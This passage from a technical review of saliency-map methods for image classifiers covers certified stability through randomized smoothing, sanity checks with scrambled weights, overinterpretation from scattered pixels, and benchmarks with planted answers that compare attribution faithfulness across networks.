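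The certified share also depends on K. If a method scored pixels at random and K were 5, each pixel would count as unimportant in about 95 percent of the copies, and about 44 percent of pixels would get the 96 votes needed to be certified as unimportant. With K at 50, almost none would. A high certified share at a small K therefore needs to be compared with the share that random scores would produce.

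At the last layer of ResNet-18, the plain gradient and guided backpropagation had very high shares of certified pixels because they produced almost the same grid for every image. Anani and colleagues also tested whether certified pixels fall in the right place. They used two-by-two grids of photographs, as in the tests of DAVE, and measured what share of the pixels certified as important lay on the correct photograph. Both methods scored about 25 percent, no better than chance.

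LRP, RISE and occlusion, which slides a patch over the image, came close to a perfect score with K at 10. Part of the improvement over larger values of K comes from the geometry of the grid. With K at 50, half the grid counts as important but the correct photograph fills only a quarter of it, so a method with every important pixel certified could score at most 50 percent. The plain gradient had the highest score at the pixels for a radius of 0.10, but so few pixels were certified that this is weak evidence.

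The researchers also deleted the pixels certified as important, starting with the smallest K, and recorded the classifier's confidence. At the pixel level, confidence fell fastest for LRP and RISE. These methods also had the most certified pixels, so the test may have removed more of the image for them. Deleting the same number of random pixels would show how much of the drop comes from the amount removed. At the last layer, even the uninformative grids caused a steep drop, which Anani and colleagues attribute to artifacts of the deletion.

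### The computing cost

Each new image needs its own certificate, which requires computing 100 maps instead of one. RISE uses 6,000 masks per map, so one certificate takes 600,000 passes through the network. Anani and colleagues limited their experiments to 100 images for this reason. For Fischer and colleagues' street scenes of about two million pixels each, labelling one image took 0.5 seconds without a certificate and 93 seconds with one.

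*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation on the class probabilities and cuts the computation needed to certify a label nearly tenfold. The method cannot be applied directly to saliency maps, because they have no class probabilities.

### Certified top-k overlap

Six years before the pixel-level certificates, Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, certified a single number for the whole map, the lowest possible top-k overlap. They scale each noisy copy's map to run from 0 to 1 and average the maps, much as in SmoothGrad. By the argument used for the radius, a change of length r can lower one pixel's average by r/σ on the Φ⁻¹ scale and raise another's by the same amount. A pixel with average a therefore stays at least level with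 a pixel with average b if

Φ(Φ⁻¹(a) − 2r/σ) ≥ b.

Suppose k is 1,000 and this condition holds between the pixels in 600th and 1,400th place. If fewer than 600 of the original top 1,000 stayed there, more than 400 pixels from outside the top 1,000 would have entered it. Only 399 pixels rank between 1,000th and 1,400th place, so at least one of the entering pixels would have started in 1,400th place or lower. It would have overtaken at least one of the original top 600, because at least one of those would have dropped out. The condition rules this out, so the overlap is at least 600.

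With infinitely many copies, σ = 0.15, r = 0.03 and an average of 0.8 for the 600th-ranked pixel, the condition allows the 1,400th pixel an average of up to 0.67. With SmoothGrad's usual 50 copies, each average could be off by 0.40, which makes the limit negative, so the condition can never hold. With 8,192 copies, the possible error is 0.031 and the limit is 0.60.

Levine and colleagues could guarantee almost nothing about the stability of scaled SmoothGrad, probably because a few extreme derivatives leave most scaled values close to zero. They solved this by setting the highest values in each noisy copy's saliency map to 1 and the rest to 0 before averaging, a step that Anani and colleagues later used too. This version gave useful guarantees on ImageNet for changes of length 0.03, which is less than changing one colour value of one pixel by 8 steps out of 255.

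*Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) replaces Gaussian noise with noise drawn uniformly from a ball around the image. On 5,000 photographs, the change barely affected how well integrated gradients located the correct picture in a grid (0.409 with uniform noise, 0.411 with Gaussian noise and 0.402 with no noise).

### Guarantees for the plain gradient

All these guarantees apply to a smoothed map. The vote doesn't include the plain map of the original image, so a pixel can be rated important even if the plain map ranks it near the bottom. The noise, at about 38 brightness steps, is visible, and the procedure doesn't check whether the classifier still gives the noisy copies the original label.

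Wicker and colleagues certify the plain gradient itself, using the gradient of the loss. They give every pixel a range of possible values and carry the ranges through the network and back, which costs about as much as four forward passes. The two-pixel score S = x₂ + max(0, x₁ − x₂) shows how this works when each pixel can change by 0.1:

| Image | Range of x₁ − x₂ | Range of each derivative |
|---|---|---|
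| (0.80, 0.20) | 0.4 to 0.8 | Exactly 1 and 0 |
| (0.55, 0.45) | −0.1 to 0.3 | 0 to 1 for both |

In the first image the ReLU can't switch, so the map can't change. In the second it can, and the ranges give no useful information. Because the calculation treats the two derivatives as unrelated, the ranges even allow the map (1, 1), which this model never produces. Such overestimates can build up from layer to layer.

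On small medical images, Wicker and colleagues got useful certificates only for networks they had trained to keep these ranges narrow, which lowered accuracy by 3 to 5 percent. The tests allowed every pixel value to change by 0.025, or about 6 steps, far more per pixel than the smoothing certificates allow. But most of the image tests certified only that no such change could produce a map highlighting a small square near a corner. A network with almost no gradient in the corners would pass even if its map changed greatly elsewhere.

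### Certificates with other subjects

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 guarantee "stability" in another sense. Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, keep the map fixed and show the classifier only the highlighted parts. They then reveal a few more parts at random and estimate how often the label stays the same. About 150 random trials are enough to estimate this rate to within 0.1 with 90 percent confidence, without smoothing the classifier. In one example, revealing three extra parts changed the label from loggerhead turtle to coral reef. A high rate of unchanged labels doesn't show that the map itself would stay the same if the image changed.

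*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) looks for a set of pixels that guarantees the label whatever values the other pixels take. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) classifies such guarantees as being about an explanation's content, not its stability, and notes that exact verification can be hard to scale.

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) applies voting to circuits, the parts of a network that researchers identify as responsible for a behaviour. The method repeatedly deletes random examples from the dataset used to find the circuit, leaving the images themselves unchanged, and counts votes for including or excluding each component. If each example has a 90 percent chance of deletion and the threshold is 0.95, the formula gives a radius of five added, removed or replaced examples.

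### Shifts and rotations

Shifting even a smooth ramp by one pixel changes it by 17 times the radius of 0.10, so the pixel-level certificates provide almost no guarantees for shifts of ordinary photographs. They also compare each pixel with the same position in the new map, even though the highlight should move when the image shifts.

Certificates against rotation exist for class labels. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) explains that they are harder to obtain because two resampled rotations in a row don't produce the same image as one rotation by the total angle. Shifts by a fraction of a pixel have the same problem, since two half-pixel shifts blur the image and one whole-pixel shift doesn't. Fischer and colleagues certified the part labels of three-dimensional point clouds under rotation, with an accuracy of 0.69, but rotating points requires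 no resampling. Proofs that saliency maps move with the image, such as those by Crabbé and van der Schaar and by Nishankar and colleagues, require exact symmetry in the network, which most deployed classifiers lack.

Stability is simpler to prove for whole-pixel shifts because a limited range contains only finitely many of them. For shifts of up to five pixels in each direction, an auditor can compute the maps for all 120 shifted images, move them back and compare them with the original. If the saliency method involves no randomness, this shows whether the map is stable under those shifts for that image and that way of filling the edges, without any smoothing. Rotation angles are continuous, so testing every tenth of a degree could still miss a jump between the tested angles.

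## Tests of whether a stable map is a correct one

A saliency map that gives every pixel the same value passes any test of stability, but it contains no information about the image or the classifier.

Attention rollout builds a map by multiplying a transformer's attention weights together, layer by layer. It was the most stable of 13 methods that Nishankar and colleagues compared on the vision transformer ViT-B/16. Its largest change under small random perturbations was 0.09, compared with 2.69 for the plain gradient. But its maps were nearly flat. Their brightest pixel fell inside a box around the object in 64 percent of the images, compared with about 61 percent for a random pixel. Attention rollout also scored lowest of the 13 in a test that hides pixels and checks whether the output changes in line with their saliency.

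### Artefact or signal

Researchers who filter or average saliency maps usually treat speckle as an artefact. Wróbel and colleagues describe the averaging step in DAVE as a way to suppress high-frequency artefacts. *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer* (2025) attributes the noise that FORGrad filters out mainly to max pooling and strides. Others think the speckle accurately shows that a model relies on scattered pixels or fine patterns. Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that noise in the gradient reflects the network's reliance on high-frequency information. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* calls the question unsettled.

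Both sides can accept that the derivatives are correct, but they disagree about whether the network's response to tiny changes in those pixels is related to how it recognises objects. The response might be a by-product of layers that skip positions, or it might exist because fine patterns distinguish the classes in the training data, and one map can contain both kinds of speckle.

### Confident predictions from scattered pixels

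Carter, Jain and colleagues, in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2021), provide the most direct evidence that networks can classify images from scattered pixels. They looked for small sets of pixels on which a classifier stays confident. Their search hides one pixel at a time, choosing the one whose removal lowers the class probability least, and keeps the last pixels remaining.

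On CIFAR-10, whose images have 1,024 pixels, the networks stayed at least 99 percent confident when shown sets of pixels that averaged less than 5 percent of the image. Carter and colleagues then kept 5 percent of the pixels in each image, about 51, and blanked the rest. They tested the original networks on these images and trained new networks on them.

| Network | Original, full images | Original, chosen 5% | New, chosen 5% | New, random 5% |
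|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% | 50.3% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 95.0% | 51.3% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 92.6% | 53.7% |

Four people tried to classify 100 of the blanked images and were right 19.2 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing and about 94 percent for people who see full images.

Hiding pixels one at a time would take too long on ImageNet, so the search used the gradient to choose a batch of pixels to hide and recomputed the gradient after each batch. Inception v3 needed an average of 9.1 percent of the image to stay 90 percent confident. These pixels were often near the border. For a photograph of a pizza, they lay mostly on the edge of the plate and the table. New networks trained on 10 percent of the pixels reached 71.4 percent accuracy, compared with about 77.5 percent for the original network on full images.

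Carter and colleagues conclude that if a model relies on such patterns, a faithful explanation should look nonsensical too. A method biased towards what people expect to see could mislead users into thinking the model works as intended.

The choice of pixels can reveal the class, which weakens the evidence from the retraining results. Suppose a program kept only the top-left pixel of every image it classified as a cat and only the top-right pixel of every image it classified as a dog. A new network could learn the class from the pixel's position alone and would match the program's accuracy. The random subsets don't control for this, because their positions carry no information about the class. Training a network on images with every kept pixel set to white would show how much the positions alone reveal.

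This objection doesn't affect the original networks, which classified blanked images correctly without having trained on them. But pixels that are sufficient on their own may not be the ones the network uses when it is given the whole image. A network might recognise a dog by its head in the full photograph and still respond to 51 scattered pixels when the rest are blanked. Carter and colleagues also found that two versions of their search selected different pixels on CIFAR-10, so an image can have more than one sufficient set.

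The subsets were also specific to the network. Another ResNet18, trained the same way on full images, classified only 25.8 percent of the first network's subsets correctly. This fits the finding that gradient maps differ greatly between networks that differ only by chance. Even an adversarially trained network stayed confident on subsets that looked meaningless.

### Useful patterns that people cannot see

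Research on adversarial examples, images with small changes that make a network give the wrong label, also supports the signal view. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attribute these errors to non-robust features, patterns in the data that predict the label well but that people can't make sense of and small pixel changes can reverse.

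Ilyas and colleagues altered each training image slightly so that a network assigned it to a different class, then labeled the image with that class. Nearly all the labels looked wrong to a person. A new network trained on these images still classified ordinary photographs well above chance, which suggests that the small changes contained patterns useful for classifying real images.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, offers another explanation, which is that the alterations contained faint traces of ordinary, robust features. Goh estimates that these traces could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of an 88 percent accuracy. This weakens the evidence but leaves most of the accuracy unexplained. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) argues that non-robust features can't be dismissed as noise or overfitting, because they help predict the labels of new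 images. It suggests that people may be unable to grasp high-frequency features spread across an image.

In a passage that Boing Boing reprints, Ilyas and colleagues write that as long as models rely on non-robust features, we can't expect explanations that are "both human-meaningful and faithful to the models themselves".

However, showing that networks use non-robust features doesn't show that the speckle in a gradient map marks them. The forum post *Possible research directions to improve the mechanistic explanation of neural networks* makes a similar point about images designed to activate parts of a network. The noise in these images could come from strides and pooling or from non-robust features, and Ilyas and colleagues provided no way to visualise those features.

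### What the scores of filtered maps can show

On ResNet50V2, Muzellec and colleagues found that a filtered gradient map scored higher than the original in tests that add or remove pixels in order of saliency. If the brightest dots in the original marked the pixels that carry the evidence, blurring them should have lowered the score. The result supports the view that the dots are artefacts, particularly since speckled maps can do well in such tests. For example, a map that ranked one of Carter and colleagues' pixel sets first would bring the network to 99 percent confidence after revealing less than 5 percent of the image.

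But a smooth map could score well even if the network relied entirely on texture, because when the test reveals a connected patch of the photograph, it reveals the texture inside the patch as well as the outline. Removing the fine detail from the photograph and recording the class score would test more directly whether the network ignores that detail.

The scores also depend on how the experimenter removes pixels. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, lists several choices that affect them, including how many pixels change at once, what replaces them, and whether the test follows the predicted class or the true one. It also cites earlier remove-and-retrain tests in which several methods did little better than a random ranking. Replacing pixels with a fixed value can distort the results, so later researchers tried replacements that look more like ordinary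 images.

### Scrambled weights and scrambled labels

A map that explains a trained network should change when the network loses what it has learned. To test maps for this, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of Inception v3 with random values, starting at the output and working back through 17 blocks of layers, and recomputed the map at each stage. In a second test, they trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95 percent of those labels, then compared the maps with those of networks trained on the real labels.

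| Method | Result when the weights are scrambled |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient, Grad-CAM | The map changes |
| Guided backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM | The map hardly changes |
| Integrated gradients, input times gradient | The object stays visible, but the signs of the values change |

Guided backpropagation produces clean maps in which the object is easy to recognise, but much of their structure evidently doesn't depend on what the network has learned. In the label test, its maps still had positive values over most of a handwritten digit after the network had trained on random labels.

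For integrated gradients, the test result depends on how similarity is measured. After the weights in several blocks were randomized, the bird in the example photograph was still visible in the map, and the rank correlation of the absolute values remained high. The rank correlation of the signed values, however, fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. A user who sees only the absolute values, displayed as brightness, could therefore mistake a map of a mostly random network for an explanation.

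Passing the test is weak evidence that a map is correct. A program could use the network's weights to seed a random-number generator and fill the map with the results. Changing the weights would change the whole map, so the program would pass. The map would also be perfectly stable when the image changed, because the program doesn't use the image.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that failing a sanity check is less conclusive than it seems, because the result depends on the images. If a picture contains one object on a plain background, the maps from a trained network and a random one may both highlight that object because nothing else is there. The researchers therefore built pictures containing several objects, such as a digit and a shape. They trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape.

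With these pictures, both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and their maps looked clearly different from those of a random network. The researchers conclude that this kind of test gives no reason to prefer one method over the other. The new version still checks only whether the map picks out the right object, not whether the dots within that object are the right ones. The researchers acknowledge that nobody knows what the correct map is.

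### A part of the score that cancels

Most gradient maps use the raw class score instead of the softmax probability. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out a weakness in this choice. Adding any function g(x) to every class score adds the gradient of g to every map, but leaves all the probabilities unchanged because softmax depends only on the differences between scores.

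Take a classifier with two pixels and two classes, whose scores are S_cat = 3x₁ and S_dog = 3x₂, and add 50x₂ to both. For the image (0.6, 0.2), the results are:

| | Original | After adding 50x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Cat score, dog score | 1.8, 0.6 | 11.8, 10.6 |
| Probability of cat | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Gradient of the cat score | (3, 0) | (3, 50) |
| Gradient of cat score minus dog score | (3, −3) | (3, −3) |

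The second pixel goes from no saliency to nearly all of it, although the two classifiers give the same probabilities for every image. The original map isn't a good guide either, because it gives the second pixel zero saliency even though brightening that pixel lowers the probability of "cat".

*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes an alteration to VGG19 that left the network's output probabilities unchanged. After the alteration, the Grad-CAM map based on raw scores highlighted the upper left corner of a photograph containing a football, while the map based on probabilities stayed the same.

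Adding the ripple g(x) = 0.01 sin(1000x₁) to every class score leaves the predictions unchanged, but it can make the first pixel's derivative change sharply when that pixel changes slightly. Some speckle in ordinary raw-score maps could come from a shared component like this. An experimenter could check by comparing a raw-score map with a map of the difference between the two highest scores, where any shared component cancels. Gradients of the probabilities also avoid the problem, but they can be tiny when one class has a probability near 1.

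Srinivas and Fleuret then try to explain why gradient maps show recognisable structure even though the probabilities don't require it. They treat each raw score as the logarithm, up to a constant, of how common an image is among pictures of that class. The gradient then points towards images that would be more typical of the class. On this account, the map shows what the network has implicitly learned about how a class looks, which may differ from what it uses to tell classes apart.

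When an 18-layer residual network was trained on CIFAR-100 so that its implicit picture of each class was closer to the real images, its gradient maps looked less noisy, but accuracy fell from 78.0 to 72.2 percent. Training that made the picture less like the real images made the maps noisier. Penalizing the length of the gradient also made the maps less noisy, with an accuracy of 76.6 percent.

The paper's most revealing experiment used the maps from all the networks to find pixels that the ordinary network did not need. It replaced the lowest-ranked pixels with the image's average value and measured the ordinary network's accuracy. The maps from the network with more realistic class pictures and from the one with the gradient penalty identified unneeded pixels better than the ordinary network's own gradient map.

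The ordinary network's gradient is exactly its response to tiny changes, so another network's map can't describe that response better. But the experiment measured which pixels the ordinary network can do without when many are removed at once, and the speckle in its own map apparently made those pixels harder to identify.

### Tests with a planted answer

All these tests are indirect because nobody knows which pixels a trained network really uses. Some researchers therefore build images with a known answer, for example by choosing where to place the only informative objects. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) show why this may not be enough. They trained a network on pictures with informative objects in the centre and at the edge, and it reached 100 percent accuracy using only the objects at the edge. A map that highlighted both would have matched the design of the pictures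 but not what the network used.

They therefore set the weights by hand as well. Their main network has 17 layers and identifies the most common colour among several coloured patches on a plain background. Its detector for each colour outputs 1 if a pixel's red, green and blue values all match exactly and 0 if any of them is off by a whole brightness level. The score for a colour is the number of matching pixels, so every pixel in the patches matters, and pixels of the same colour matter equally.

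Zhang and colleagues compared each map with this known answer, using an average of precision and recall and a pass mark of 0.5. Several results depended on a setting that users have to guess in practice:

- Integrated gradients failed with a black baseline but passed when the baseline had the true background colour, a dark grey only 20 brightness steps away.
- LIME, which scores whole segments of an image, passed or failed depending on the program that divided the image into segments.
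- DeepSHAP, which compares the network's activations with those for reference images, found the relevant pixels but often got the sign of their effect wrong.
- Grad-CAM passed for pixels that support the class, after the researchers had blurred the correct answer to match its coarse maps.

They also tested the pixel-removal scores. Networks often behave unpredictably on images unlike those they trained on, so they built a version of the network that gives erratic outputs when a pixel has an unfamiliar colour. They then compared each removal test's ranking of the methods with the ranking based on the known answer. The table gives the rank correlations. Sensitivity-N hides groups of pixels and compares the change in the output with those pixels' total saliency.

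| Test | Ordinary version | Erratic on unfamiliar colours |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.81 | 0.65 |

In the erratic version, the insertion ranking was almost unrelated to the correct ranking. This weakens the case for filtered maps, which rests largely on insertion and deletion scores. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their network doesn't fully resemble a trained one, so the size of the effect may differ in practice.

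The hand-built network is also unsuitable for testing stability and correctness together, because faint noise would change nearly every pixel's colour by at least one brightness level. This would switch the detectors off, so the prediction would fail along with the map.

Casper and colleagues (2023) put trojans into trained networks so that the correct map would be known. A trojan is a hidden rule that makes a network give a chosen label whenever a certain trigger appears in the image. The correct map is 1 on the trigger and 0 elsewhere. They computed maps with 16 methods from a standard software library and measured each map's average absolute difference from the correct one.

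Most methods usually beat a simple edge detector, but all except one almost always did worse than a blank map. The exception was a simple method that Zeiler and Fergus published in 2013.

This result is less bad than it sounds, because the measure heavily penalises faint saliency outside the trigger. Suppose the trigger covers 2,500 of an image's 50,176 pixels. A blank map then has an average error of 0.050. A map with the trigger at full brightness and a faint value of 0.06 everywhere else has a higher error, 0.057, even though anyone could see the trigger in it.

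Casper similarly argues that a map doesn't have to cover the whole trigger for a person to see that the trigger matters. But the blank map is also a weak baseline, since a map could score better by highlighting a single pixel of the trigger and nothing else.

### The explanation gap

If the plain gradient is taken as the correct account of the network, the cost of smoothing is the distance between the smoothed map and the gradient. In their paper on the trade-off between complexity and faithfulness, Mehrpanah and colleagues call this the explanation gap. They treat a smoothed map as the gradient of a substitute model f̃ and define the gap between it and the original model f as

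G = ∫ ‖∇f(x) − ∇f̃(x)‖² dx,

taken over the training images. The plain gradient map has a gap of zero by definition.

The substitute model is usually only implicit, so they measure something simpler. They compute each map's average spatial frequency, weighted by power, and record how far it moves from the plain gradient's average. The table gives this change over 1,000 images, in the same scaled units for every method.

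| Method | Small convolutional network | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.104 | 0.017 | 0.001 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.097 | 0.130 | 0.041 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.090 | 0.031 | 0.000 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.003 |

The gap due to smoothness is largest for SmoothGrad on the small network and for Grad-CAM on the two larger ones. Retraining the small network with softplus instead of ReLU reduced SmoothGrad's gap to 0.005, because the network's gradient was already smoother and left less to remove. Guided backpropagation has a gap of zero on ViT-B/16, probably because the method changes only how gradients pass through ReLUs, and this transformer uses GELU instead.

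Two maps can have nearly the same average frequency and still highlight different pixels. Turning a map upside down leaves its average frequency the same, so the measured gap would be zero even though the turned map marks the wrong pixels. Mehrpanah and colleagues consider insensitivity to shifts and rotations an advantage, but it means their measure depends on how rough a map is, regardless of where the roughness lies. Integrated gradients, for example, multiplies its averaged gradients by the difference between the image and a baseline, yet its measured gap is only 0.007 on the small network.

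The gap also can't show whether speckle is an artefact. It is measured against the plain gradient, so all removed speckle counts as lost information. If the speckle comes from strides and pooling and has no role in recognition, a large gap could mean that the method removed a lot of speckle.

### Stability and faithfulness on newer networks

The 2026 comparison by Nishankar and colleagues lets readers check stability and faithfulness on the same eight networks. SmoothGrad was more stable than the plain gradient on all eight. The table compares the two methods on two other measures. Response match indicates how well saliency agrees with the change in the output as the test hides 448 pixels at a time. Share on object is the proportion of saliency within the object's exact outline. A random map would average 0.18.

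| Network | Response match: plain, SmoothGrad | Share on object: plain, SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.14, 0.11 | 0.44, 0.46 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.05, −0.03 | 0.30, 0.40 |
| Swin-B | 0.16, 0.03 | 0.29, 0.37 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.23, −0.27 | 0.32, 0.43 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.31, −0.33 | 0.28, 0.38 |
| MobileViT | 0.04, −0.04 | 0.46, 0.44 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.11, 0.13 | 0.43, 0.43 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.16, 0.09 | 0.38, 0.45 |

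On PVT-v2 and MaxViT-S, SmoothGrad put more saliency on the object and made the maps more stable, but the response match went from positive to negative. A viewer would probably prefer the SmoothGrad maps, even though by this measure they are a worse guide to how the network responds.

The evidence isn't strong. The response match fell on six of the eight networks, but if falls and rises were equally likely, it would fall on at least six about one time in seven. Across all the methods with complete results, the differences in response match narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. Like insertion and deletion, the measure hides pixels, so it may have the same weakness that Zhang and colleagues found in those tests.

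A second faithfulness test found no method that did consistently better across the eight networks. The test ran 20 trials per image, hiding 224 random pixels in each, and correlated the hidden pixels' total saliency with the change in the output. Average scores ranged only from −0.07 to 0.09. The scores for single images had a standard deviation of 0.22 to 0.25, about what 20 trials would produce if saliency and the change in output were unrelated. Averaging over 1,000 images should reduce this chance variation to about 0.007, so some of the averages may reflect real differences within a network. Each trial hid less than half a percent of the image, which may be too little to distinguish good maps from bad ones.
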